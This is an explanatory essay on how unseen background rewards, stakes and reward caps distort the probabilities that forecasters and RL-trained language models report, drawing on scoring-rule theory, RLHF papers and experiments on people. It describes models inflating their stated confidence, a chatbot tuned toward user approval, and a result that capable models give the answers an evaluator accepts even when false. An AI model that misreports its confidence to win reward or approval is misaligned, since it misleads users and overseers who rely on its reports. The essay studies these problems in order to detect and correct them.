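# How unseen background rewards distort what a trained model reports

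## Scoring rules, training rewards and what a report is

A language model might answer a factual question and say it is 80 per cent sure. But when something depends on the answer, it might act as if the chance were 60 per cent, turning down bets that would be worth taking at 80 per cent. The person who asked sees only the 80 per cent, and can't tell from it whether the company that trained the model rewarded confident answers or the model is just bad at putting numbers on its own uncertainty.

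Human forecasters present the same problem, and most of the terms used here come from the theory of how to pay them. The *report* is what the model or person states, either a probability or a plain claim. The *belief* is the probability the reporter acts on. The *evaluator* is whoever reads the report and must judge what the reporter believes. A *background reward* is any part of the reporter's payoff, other than the score for accuracy, that the evaluator does not see. The *inflation* of the report is the 20 points between 60 and 80.

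### Paying for an honest probability

Some payment rules that look fair encourage exaggeration. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70 per cent chance of sun, 20 of cloud and 10 of rain. Her client pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave the actual outcome. On average, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports honestly, but 0.7 if she says that sun is certain.

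A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a stated probability whose expected value is highest when the statement equals the belief. The best-known one is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster with belief 0.7 who states *r*. With probability 0.7 she pays (1 − *r*)², and with probability 0.3 she pays *r*². Her expected penalty is

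0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and her report can't reduce it. The squared term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at *r* = 0.7.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores negative infinity if it happens. The table compares the two rules for a belief of 0.7, with the log score's sign reversed so that both are penalties.

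| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | unlimited |

Both penalties are almost flat near the belief. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by ten points adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and the model that says 80 on a belief of 60 adds only 0.04. So a proper scoring rule discourages small lies rather weakly, and a modest reward from elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. The proof of honesty also assumes that the score is the reporter's only reward.

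### How a language model gets its rewards

A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly through *reinforcement learning*: the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, while a separate penalty kept the model close to an earlier version of itself. For mathematics and programming, a simple rule could set the reward by checking the final number or running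 the code against tests. Trained with rewards of this kind, a first version of the model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a mathematics competition.

Most questions have no answer key, so developers usually rely on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a *reward model* on them, and then train the first model to score well with the reward model. Raters usually compare two answers and pick one. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, and the further one answer's number is above another's, the higher the predicted chance that a rater would prefer it. The number is therefore a prediction of approval, and accuracy counts only as far as raters notice it and care about it. Lambert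 calls this signal "at best a proxy objective".

Developers usually want to reward several things at once, but the algorithm needs a single number per answer. The simplest solution is to multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images, trained with a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on following a set format. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that some developers also reward answers for being close to a target length, and others for being short. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language. Its own tests showed that this slightly lowered performance, but the company kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. Developers rarely document such small trades of accuracy for approval.

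Rewards can be combined in ways other than addition. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model earns a high reward only if its answer is both safe and helpful, and an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing however helpful it is. Under a plain sum, a high score on one count can make up for a low score on another, so a charming style can offset the penalty for an error.

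An experiment at Meta shows the effect of changing a reward's weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji, a "Love" reaction, on a chatbot's message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the weights governed how strongly it shaped the shared model, so the three scores were not added together for each answer. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts drew 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28 per cent more. As the weight on hearts rose, helpfulness scores fell and the tone became bubblier. The model also learned to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"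 when it was trained too hard for hearts.

People in that test received answers from one of three models that differed only in a single weight, and they could not have identified the model from any single answer. Readers of a model's reports are normally in this position. Lambert remarks that leading research on these methods often stays inside large companies. Meta's published weights are an exception. Even the weights would tell a reader less than they seem to, because a weight of 0.3 on a reward that varies widely between answers can matter more than 0.7 on one that hardly varies, and a reward model is itself a large network with no written list of what it favours.

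### Rewards tied to the event, and rewards tied to the report

A background reward can affect a report in two ways. The reporter may have a *stake* in the event, meaning a gain or loss she receives if it happens, whatever she reported. A forecaster who owns shares in an umbrella company has a stake in rain. The reward may also depend on the report itself, as when a client tips forecasters who sound sure.

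A stake in the outcome and a reward that depends on the report distort reports under different conditions. Neyman points out that a scoring rule stays proper if we add any amount that depends only on the outcome, since the expert has no control over the outcome. A stake therefore doesn't change the report of an expert who cares only about her average winnings and cannot influence the event. It distorts her report when money is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other, which is how unseen wealth can affect a forecast. A reward that depends on the report changes what even an expert who simply maximises her average payoff will say, because her report affects how much she receives.

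For language models, this suggests looking at the second kind first. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards higher average reward, and DeepSeek's procedure subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to each question, so a bonus that all 16 receive equally cancels out. Rewards for tone, length or approval differ between answers, so they remain after the subtraction. A stake could still matter for a model whose actions affect the event, such as an agent forecasting whether its own project will succeed.

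Scoring rules and training also act at different times. As Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a scoring rule rewards someone whose wants are already fixed, in the same situation where she reports. Training shapes the model beforehand, and developers hope that honest habits will carry over to conversations without rewards. By the same logic, habits created by a background reward will persist after the reward has stopped.

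### What "belief" can mean for a model

Inflation is the gap between a report and a belief, so measuring it requires an estimate of the belief. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, and some think the word misleadingly compares models with people. Some philosophers hold that a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this standard in an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all of a model's responses, and found that it could for highly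 capable models. When estimated from responses to one type of prompt, the number ranked responses to the other type correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models did much worse.

For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of that predictive power. This is reassuring about how much information a report carries, but less so about whether the report is inflated. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the hidden number using the model's own stated probabilities, so if a model always overstated by 20 points, the hidden number would also be 20 points too high and would predict decisions just as well. The overstatement would show up in the model's thresholds instead. If told to act whenever the probability exceeds 33 per cent, the model would seem to wait until 53. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models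 whose thresholds they plot, had thresholds close to the instructed ones, which is decent evidence against large inflation in those tasks. Weaker models had thresholds further from the instructed ones, but that could also be because they follow instructions badly.

Decisions can also reveal information that a stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability contained all the relevant information the model had, also knowing the decision would not help an observer predict who was really ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout and about 5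 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. But this method would not detect a model that added the same amount to every belief it reported, because the inflated reports would contain the same information. Yamin and colleagues also warn that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

Other methods try to bypass the stated number:

- *Token probabilities.* Before each fragment of text (a token), the model computes a probability for every possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option serves as an estimate of belief.
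- *Repeated sampling.* The researcher asks the same question many times and looks at how the answers spread.
- *Probes.* A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some quantity, such as confidence, from the language model's internal activations.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities, spoken confidence and probes on factual questions that a model could answer or decline. GPT-4o's raw token probabilities were far too extreme, and matched its accuracy only after the researchers divided the underlying scores by about four. The corrected probabilities predicted well when the model would decline, and did so better than the raw ones. Spoken confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong, but it also helped predict declining in all four models. The correlation between spoken confidence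 and token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. What counts as a model's belief therefore depends partly on which measure the researcher picks, and a gap of a few points between a stated and an estimated probability should not count as misreporting.

The probes, which need access to a model's internals, detected information behind both measures in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that separated confident from unconfident answers. The model declined to answer 66.5 per cent of the time when they pushed the activations to the unconfident end of this direction, and 7 per cent when they pushed them to the confident end. Of the results discussed here, this is the best evidence that an internal estimate drives behaviour and does not merely accompany it. The evidence still concerns confidence rather than truth, because the activations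 were only slightly better than chance at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Repeated sampling measures a belief that depends on both the model and the text in front of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. A fair comparison therefore takes the report and the estimate from the same point in the same conversation.

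None of these estimates is wholly independent of the background reward, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of rewarded text. If raters preferred a particular answer for its tone, training raised both its token probability and its share of repeated samples. An estimate is safer if it was taken before that training or is based on decisions in which the model has to give something up.

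### False beliefs, misreports and calibration

Suppose a model's answers are right 60 per cent of the time when it reports being 80 per cent sure. If it also acts as though its chance of being right is 80 per cent, its belief is false but it reports that belief accurately, and better evidence or better training on the subject helps. If it acts as though the chance is 60 per cent, its belief is sound and the report is inflated, so trainers have to change how they reward the report.

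Friedl and colleagues mark this difference by calling an answer truthful if it states what is true and honest if it states what the answerer believes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly signal offside and he gives offside, his decision is honest but not truthful. Rewarding true answers usually rewards honesty too, because the answerer has the best chance of being right by saying what it believes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the model can learn to predict, the most capable models will give the answers the evaluator would accept, even when those answers are false.

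*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 40 per cent, the event happens 40 per cent of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups reports by the probability stated and averages the gaps between those probabilities and the observed frequencies. It describes a long run of reports, and reporting each probability honestly can make the error larger. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true chances lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always says 50 per cent has an error close to zero. One who states each true chance exactly never repeats a number, so every group holds a single event with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least a third.

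Haghtalab and colleagues had examined such failures systematically in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). They call a measure "truthful" if it rewards forecasters for stating the real probabilities. The Brier score is truthful but does not measure calibration, because someone who correctly says 50 per cent for every toss of a fair coin still receives a penalty of 0.25 on each toss. Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that is truthful and also measures calibration. It splits the reports in two at a cut-off, adds up the differences between stated probabilities and outcomes in each part, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all possible cut-offs.

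Even a perfect measure of calibration compares a model's reports only with outcomes, so it cannot show whether they match the model's beliefs. Suppose a model acts as if each claim in a set has a 60 per cent chance of being true, but reports 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of the claims turn out to be true, its reports will look perfectly calibrated, and it would score worse by reporting what it believes.

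## An expert whose unseen wealth depends on the event

Suppose an expert forecasts whether two companies will merge, and owns shares that will rise if they do. The evaluator pays her under a proper scoring rule but doesn't know about the shares. If she dislikes risk, she does best to report a probability lower than the one she believes, because a lower report earns her more if the merger fails, which is when she will be poorer.

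Kadane and Winkler (1987) described this problem in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had argued that evaluators could ignore an expert's attitude to risk as long as they kept the payments small. Kadane and Winkler replied that small payments are not enough, and that the rest of the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event. They gave a fuller account in 1988, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It calls the extra requirement the no-stakes condition, and covers three ways of obtaining a probability:

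- *Scoring rules*, such as the Brier score.
- *Lotteries.* The expert compares a prize that she wins if the event happens with a ticket that wins the same prize with a known chance. The chance at which she has no preference counts as her probability.
- *Promissory notes.* A note pays a fixed sum if the event happens. The highest price she would pay for it, as a share of that sum, counts as her probability.

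An expert who values every extra pound equally reports her belief under all three methods. A risk-averse expert with no stake still does so under the lottery method. Under scoring rules and notes, her report approaches her belief only as the payments shrink towards zero. If she is risk-averse and also has a stake, her report can differ from her belief under all three methods.

### The Brier case

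A *utility function* u(W) measures how much a total wealth of W is worth to the expert. Its slope, u′(W), is how much one more pound is worth to her. For a risk-averse person, the slope falls as wealth rises.

Let *p* be her belief and *r* her report. Before the evaluator pays her anything, she will have wealth W₁ if the event happens and W₀ if it does not. The evaluator pays a fee of *k* minus *k* times the Brier penalty, so she receives *k*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the event happens and *k*[1 − *r*²] if it does not. She picks the *r* that maximises

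*p* u(W₁ + *k*[1 − (1 − *r*)²]) + (1 − *p*) u(W₀ + *k*[1 − *r*²]).

Raising *r* a little increases her payment at the rate 2*k*(1 − *r*) if the event happens, and reduces it at the rate 2*kr* if it does not. At the best report the two effects balance once we weight each by its probability and by the value of a pound in that outcome. When *k* is small, the payments hardly change her wealth, so we can take those values at W₁ and W₀. This gives

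*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p* u′(W₁) / ((1 − *p*) u′(W₀)).

The left side is the odds she states. The right side is the odds she believes, multiplied by the value of a pound if the event happens relative to its value if it does not. The size of the fee does not appear on either side, so making it even smaller would not bring her report closer to her belief.

With logarithmic utility, u′(W) = 1/W, so an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose the expert believes the event has a probability of 0.60, and will have 200 if it happens and 100 if it does not. Her stated odds are (0.6/0.4) × (100/200) = 0.75, so she reports a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. The inflation is minus 17 points, enough to put her report below 0.50 even though her belief is above it.

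With a maximum fee of £1, an honest report would earn her 84p if the event happened and 64p if it did not. Her actual report earns her about 67p if it happens and 82p if it does not. This lowers her average payment by about 3p, but it insures her by moving money into the outcome where each penny is worth twice as much to her.

Kadane and Winkler (1988) found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market in equilibrium, which the formula above may explain. Suppose the expert can freely buy or sell a claim that pays £1 if the event happens, at a market price of *m*. She trades until another small purchase would make her no better off, which happens when *p* u′(W₁)(1 − *m*) = (1 − *p*) u′(W₀)*m*. The right side of the formula above then equals *m*/(1 − *m*), so her report equals the market price whatever she believes. Her belief affects how many claims she holds, but the evaluator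 does not see her holdings.

### One report, many beliefs

An evaluator who receives a report of 0.43 cannot work backwards without knowing the expert's wealth. With logarithmic utility, all of these experts would give the same report:

| Belief | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.43 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 100 |

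Offering the expert more bets does not solve the problem if the evaluator is also unsure how much she values money in each outcome. Economists call her utility *state-dependent* if the value she places on a given sum depends on which outcome occurs. This can happen even if her wealth is the same in every outcome. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together, so her willingness to bet on his recovery reflects both her belief and her wish to spend money with him.

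No set of ordinary bets can separate the expert's belief from her utilities, because a change in the utilities can always offset a change in the belief. The expert in the example above weights her utility by 0.6 if the event happens and 0.4 if it does not. Someone with a belief of 3/7 (about 0.43) would make exactly the same choices if her utility were 1.4 times as large when the event happens and 0.7 times as large when it does not, since 3/7 × 1.4 = 0.6 and 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.4. Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, called this difficulty serious in a letter that Tsakas quotes, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

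Some theorists reply that the expert's real belief does not matter, since all the matching pairs of belief and utility predict the same choices. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict her bets. It does not help an investor who wants to use her forecast in his own decision, because his money does not depend on her shares.

### Why lottery tickets are not enough

Many experimenters avoid the problem of risk aversion by rewarding a better report with a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Under a Brier rule, that chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not.

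Write D₁ for the utility the expert gains by winning if the event happens, and D₀ for the utility she gains by winning if it does not. The part of her expected utility that depends on her report is

*p* D₁[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) D₀[1 − *r*²],

and it is highest when

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p* D₁ / ((1 − *p*) D₀).

If she has no stake, the prize is worth the same to her either way, so she reports her belief however risk-averse she is. With a stake, D₁ and D₀ differ. For the expert with wealth of 200 or 100 and a prize of 10, D₁ is ln(210/200), or 0.049, and D₀ is ln(110/100), or 0.095, so her report is again about 0.43. Tsakas (2021) derives the same condition in *Identification of misreported beliefs* and notes that it also holds for the lottery method that Kadane and Winkler studied.

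Rewarding the expert with lottery tickets would work if her stake in the event also came in tickets, so that everything she could gain was a chance at the same prize. An experimenter who creates the stake can arrange this, but an evaluator cannot if the expert already owns shares.

### How far people's reports move

Laboratory studies can measure the size of the distortion because the experimenter sets the stake. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) worked with 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso, where exchange rates let them offer large rewards. Each participant considered 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice. The researchers therefore knew the true chances, which ranged from 3 to 90 per cent, and could tell what an accurate belief would be. For each event, participants chose one of 149 pairs of payments rather than naming a probability.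 Each pair corresponded to a probability under a Brier rule, with a maximum payment of 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). At the end, the researchers drew one event at random and paid for it.

The control group had no other money at stake. One group would receive a bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened, and another would receive 8,000. Two more groups received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event. Winning bets paid back double the amount in one group and four times the amount in the other. The last two groups had no bonus or bet. One had all its payments multiplied by ten, and the other chose among those same large payments knowing they were imaginary.

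The table gives two results for the simplest kind of event, such as rolling a number from 1 to 25. The middle column is the reported probability for an event with a true chance of 80 per cent, calculated from Armantier and Treich's fitted curves. People in every group overstated small chances and understated large ones. The last column gives the chance at which their reports were right.

| Group | Report when the true chance is 80% | Chance reported correctly |
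|---|---|---|
| Control | 74% | 48% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 69% | 43% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 64% | 39% |
| Bet paying double | 69% | 49% |
| Bet paying four times | 64% | 40% |
| Payments ten times as large | 61% | 50% |
| Imaginary payments | 78% | 50% |

The bonuses lowered reports, but by less than the theory predicts, and they made no visible difference for the least likely events. With a bonus of 2,000 francs, a risk-averse person should report a probability of 25 per cent correctly, because at that report the scoring rule pays 2,000 francs more if the event does not happen, so her total income is the same either way. With a bonus of 8,000 francs, she should report too low a probability for every event. These predictions hold for any degree of risk aversion, so mild risk aversion does not explain the shortfall. The participants may have only partly taken the bonus into account.

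Betting produced a weaker version of the market result. In theory, people who bet some but not all of their money should report 50 per cent when a winning bet pays double and 25 per cent when it pays four times, whatever they believe. Actual reports rose with the true chance, though less steeply than in the control group. People bet heavily on likely events but lowered the chances they reported for them.

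Larger rewards for accuracy also made reports worse. When payments were ten times as large, the payment from the scoring rule was itself a serious gamble, and people reduced the risk by moving their reports towards 50 per cent. Imaginary payments gave the least biased answers on average, but also the noisiest.

People may overlook an opportunity to hedge unless it is obvious. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, first tested this in London with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. The first mover gains by cooperating only if the second mover cooperates too. Participants decided what they would do in each role, and were paid under a Brier-type rule to guess how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate as second movers. Thirty people were paid for both the game and the guess, so they could cooperate and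 insure themselves with a pessimistic guess. Another thirty were paid for only one of the two, selected at random, which removed the insurance. The groups hardly differed. Sixteen people cooperated as first movers in the first group and 17 in the second, and their average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18.

The incentive to hedge in that game was small, so Blanco and colleagues designed a second game, in Copenhagen, where the incentive was strong and easy to see. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices differed. Each also guessed the other's choice, and a correct guess made with full confidence earned the maximum of 15 points. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the other would also choose X was sure of 15 or 16 points. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 players made this kind of combined choice and guess, compared with 12 of 74 when only one task paid. The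 difference is only borderline significant, with p-values of 0.058 and 0.048 on two tests. The players' own explanations are more convincing. In a questionnaire afterwards, 15 of the 40 described the hedge, compared with 2 of the 74.

Some players noticed the chance to hedge and did not take it, but they expected others to hedge and chose the best reply to that, so the chance to hedge changed even their beliefs. Paying players for only one randomly chosen task eliminated deliberate hedging in the game, though some still made choices that looked like hedging, often because they were guessing at random.

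Together, the two studies suggest that a stake shifts reports by several points when it is large and obvious, and may have no effect when its connection to the event is obscure. An expert who owns shares in the company she is forecasting probably sees the connection. Armantier and Treich add that stakes outside the laboratory are often far larger than any fee for a forecast.

### Recovering the belief

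If the evaluator knows the expert's wealth in each outcome and her utility function, he can undo the distortion. In the logarithmic example, he multiplies her stated odds of 0.75 by 200/100 to get odds of 1.5, which correspond to her belief of 0.60. Without that knowledge, another small bet is not enough. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that an evaluator who cannot see the expert's stakes cannot recover her belief from the rate at which she will trade money in one outcome for money in the other. The result holds even if he knows her utility function and can run several experiments.

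*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) offers two kinds of procedure. One relies on bounded utility, the assumption that money can improve or worsen a person's life only so much. Large enough payments then outweigh whatever the expert already has.

An invented example shows how large the stakes may need to be. Suppose the expert, whose wealth is £200 or £100 depending on the event, has an S-shaped (logistic) utility function that rises mostly within a few hundred pounds of zero and levels off at great wealth and great debt. The evaluator uses the lottery method, but winning now brings a gain and losing brings an equal fine. The expert's belief is 0.60. If the gain and fine are £10, she reports about 0.44. At £100 she reports 0.47, at £500 she reports 0.59, and at £1,000 she reports 0.60 to two decimal places. To get an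 accurate report, the evaluator has to threaten her with a fine several times her wealth. Tsakas objects that such a procedure is either very expensive or has to use imaginary money, and that it also needs many choices.

Jaffray and Karni's other approach infers the expert's wealth in each outcome from her choices before asking about probabilities. Such an inference could use choices that pay only if the event happens, such as one between a fixed sum and a coin toss for £100. The probability of the event affects both options equally, so her choice depends on her wealth if the event happens. With logarithmic utility, she values the coin toss at £44.95 if that wealth is £200 and at £41.42 if it is £100. By asking the same question about each outcome, the evaluator could work out both levels of wealth and then correct her report.

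This requires him to know the shape of her utility function and to measure her choices precisely, since doubling her wealth changed her answer by only £3.53. It also requires the stake to be money, but Tsakas points out that in many important cases people care about the outcome for other reasons. A surgeon forecasting the result of an operation has a reputation at stake, and a party supporter forecasting an election wants her side to win.

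#### A test for the direction of the bias

Tsakas proposed a less demanding test that shows whether the report is above or below the expert's belief, without recovering the belief itself. The evaluator needs an action that everyone agrees would make the event more likely, though nobody has to know by how much. If the event is a Democratic candidate's victory, the evaluator might donate to the campaign.

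He first asks the expert for a probability and pays her in chances to win a prize. He then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, if the coin lands heads, the expert receives the prize and the campaign receives the donation, and if it lands tails, neither receives anything. In the second, only the expert receives money on heads, and only the campaign does on tails. If she prefers the first toss, her report is above her belief. If she prefers the second, it is below, and if she has no preference, her report is honest.

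The donation raises the probability of the event from *p* to *p*′. The prize adds *p*D₁ + (1 − *p*)D₀ to her expected utility without the donation and *p*′D₁ + (1 − *p*′)D₀ with it. The difference is (*p*′ − *p*)(D₁ − D₀), so she wants the prize and the donation together exactly when D₁ is larger than D₀, however much the donation raises the probability. By the formula for lottery tickets, she also reports too high a probability exactly when D₁ is larger than D₀. The ratio D₁/D₀ therefore determines both choices.

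The prize is worth less to the expert if the event happens, because she will then have 200 rather than 100. She prefers to win it when the evaluator has not made the event more likely, so she chooses the second coin toss, which reveals that her report of 0.43 is too low. An expert with the same report and no stake in the event would be indifferent between the tosses.

The test requires odds of exactly fifty-fifty, and the evaluator must pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that the donation does not affect the first report. The action must also matter to the expert only through its effect on the event. In Tsakas's example, a young economist forecasts whether a journal will accept her paper. The evaluator could put in a good word with the editor, but not if the economist thinks lobbying is wrong, because then the action itself would change how she feels about the outcome.

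#### A question in which the expert has no stake

In his later paper, Tsakas shows how to recover the belief by asking about something else. Suppose the paralysed man takes part in a trial that gives him a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise a placebo. His wife knows these chances but not which he received. The evaluator asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and if he does not. Once his health is settled, she does not care which he took, so winnings from a bet on the placebo are worth the same to her either way. Existing methods can therefore elicit honest answers to both questions.

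Suppose she answers 25 per cent if he recovers and 56.25 per cent if he does not. These must average to the 50 per cent she was told, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. She must therefore put his overall chance of recovery at 20 per cent. The chance she gives to his taking the placebo and recovering is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.50 chance of the placebo gives 10 per cent, her estimate of his chance of recovering without the drug.

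When no trial is available, the evaluator can use a report of uncertain reliability instead. The evaluator might tell the expert that a doctor predicts recovery, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a fraud whose predictions mean nothing. The method works only if the expert believes the stated chance and has no stake in the substitute question once the event is settled. She must also update her beliefs by the rules of probability, or the evaluator must have other data to correct for her errors.

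### What carries over to a trained model

The same formulas show when a stake could distort the reports of a model trained by reinforcement learning. This is a derivation, and not a finding from experiments on models. Suppose a model states a probability *r* and receives an accuracy reward of S₁(*r*) if the event happens and S₀(*r*) if it does not, from a proper scoring rule. It also receives a fixed bonus B if the event happens, whatever it reported. Its expected total reward is

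*p*[S₁(*r*) + B] + (1 − *p*)S₀(*r*) = *p*S₁(*r*) + (1 − *p*)S₀(*r*) + *p*B.

The last term does not contain *r*, so the best report is still *p* however large the bonus is, just as it is for an expert who cares only about her average winnings. The bonus may make training noisier, because a report can coincide with the bonus by chance, but it does not raise or lower the average report.

This changes if the developer caps the total reward. Suppose the accuracy reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the bonus is 1. If the total is capped at 1, the bonus alone reaches the cap whenever the event happens, and accuracy adds nothing. The report then affects the reward only if the event does not happen, so the best report is zero whatever the model believes.

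With a cap of 1.5, the model still has a reason to report low probabilities accurately. If the event happens, the total is 2 − (1 − *r*)², which reaches the cap at *r* = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Below that point, raising the report toward the model's belief still increases its expected reward. Above it, raising the report adds nothing if the event happens and reduces the reward if it does not. A model with any belief above 0.29 therefore does best by reporting 0.29, so an evaluator would see the same number for events the model considers 30 per cent likely and events it considers 95 per cent likely.

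A smooth concave function, one whose slope falls as the total rises, has a gentler effect. If training maximises the expected value of *f*(total), with T₁ and T₀ as the totals in the two outcomes, the same steps as for the expert give

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p* *f*′(T₁) / ((1 − *p*) *f*′(T₀)).

Suppose *f* is the logarithm and, before any accuracy reward, the model receives 2 if the event happens and 1 if it does not. When the accuracy reward is tiny, a model that believes the event has a probability of 0.60 reports 0.43, just as the expert does. When the accuracy reward ranges from 0 to 1, the model reports about 0.49, so a larger accuracy reward reduces the distortion in this example but does not remove it.

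A stake also distorts the report if the report can influence the event, as when an agent forecasting the success of its own project wins more resources with a confident forecast. If a report one point higher raises the chance of success by *c* points, then under the Brier rule the best report satisfies

*r* − *p* = *c*(B + 2*r* − 1)/2,

where *p* is the chance of success given that report. With a bonus of 2 and *c* = 0.05, a chance of 0.60 goes with a report of about 0.66. This distortion needs no concave function, and here it raises the report, while a risk-averse expert with the same kind of stake would lower hers.

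A developer can check for the wealth effect by looking at how the training code combines rewards, which is much easier than discovering a person's investments. The distortion arises only when the code applies the cap or the concave function to the sum of the bonus and the accuracy reward. The developer can remove it by transforming the bonus alone and then adding the accuracy reward. Capping the bonus alone does no harm because the capped bonus still does not depend on the report.

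## A confidence report that also wins approval

Suppose a company's chief strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high. She is paid for accuracy, but she also wants the project for her division, and he will fund development only if she reports at least 50 per cent. Whether she gets the project depends on her report, unlike the value of the expert's shares, so she has a reason to exaggerate even if she values every extra pound equally.

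The example comes from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012). With invented numbers, suppose the officer pays her £10,000 times one minus the Brier penalty, the project is worth £3,000 to her, and she believes the chance of high demand is 0.40. Raising her report to 0.50 lowers her expected pay by £10,000 × 0.1², or £100, but wins her the project.

Boutilier proposes deducting from her pay whatever the decision is worth to her. If the project goes ahead, she gains £3,000 from it and loses £3,000 in pay, so only her accuracy affects her total. He proves that every payment rule that guarantees honesty is a proper score minus what the decision she brings about is worth to the expert. If the project would benefit her only when demand is high, the deduction must also depend on demand.

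The deduction may discourage the expert from reporting at all. If the maximum fee were £1,000, she would have to pay the officer at least £2,000 whenever the project went ahead, so she would do better to stay silent if she expected him to fund it anyway. He can solve this by adding a flat £3,000 to every payment, which does not change her best report but makes an honest report expensive for him. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's own.

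The officer must also know what the project is worth to her. Suppose he knows only that the value is between £2,900 and £3,300, so he deducts £2,900. She may still gain up to £400 by getting the project. Exaggerating by 20 points costs her £10,000 × 0.2² = £400, so she may exaggerate by up to 20 points. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. He also notes that misreports matter only when they change the decision, so the officer can save money by making the penalty steep near the cut-off and gentle elsewhere. Keeping the cut-off secret weakens the incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it.

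### An agent that gains from approval

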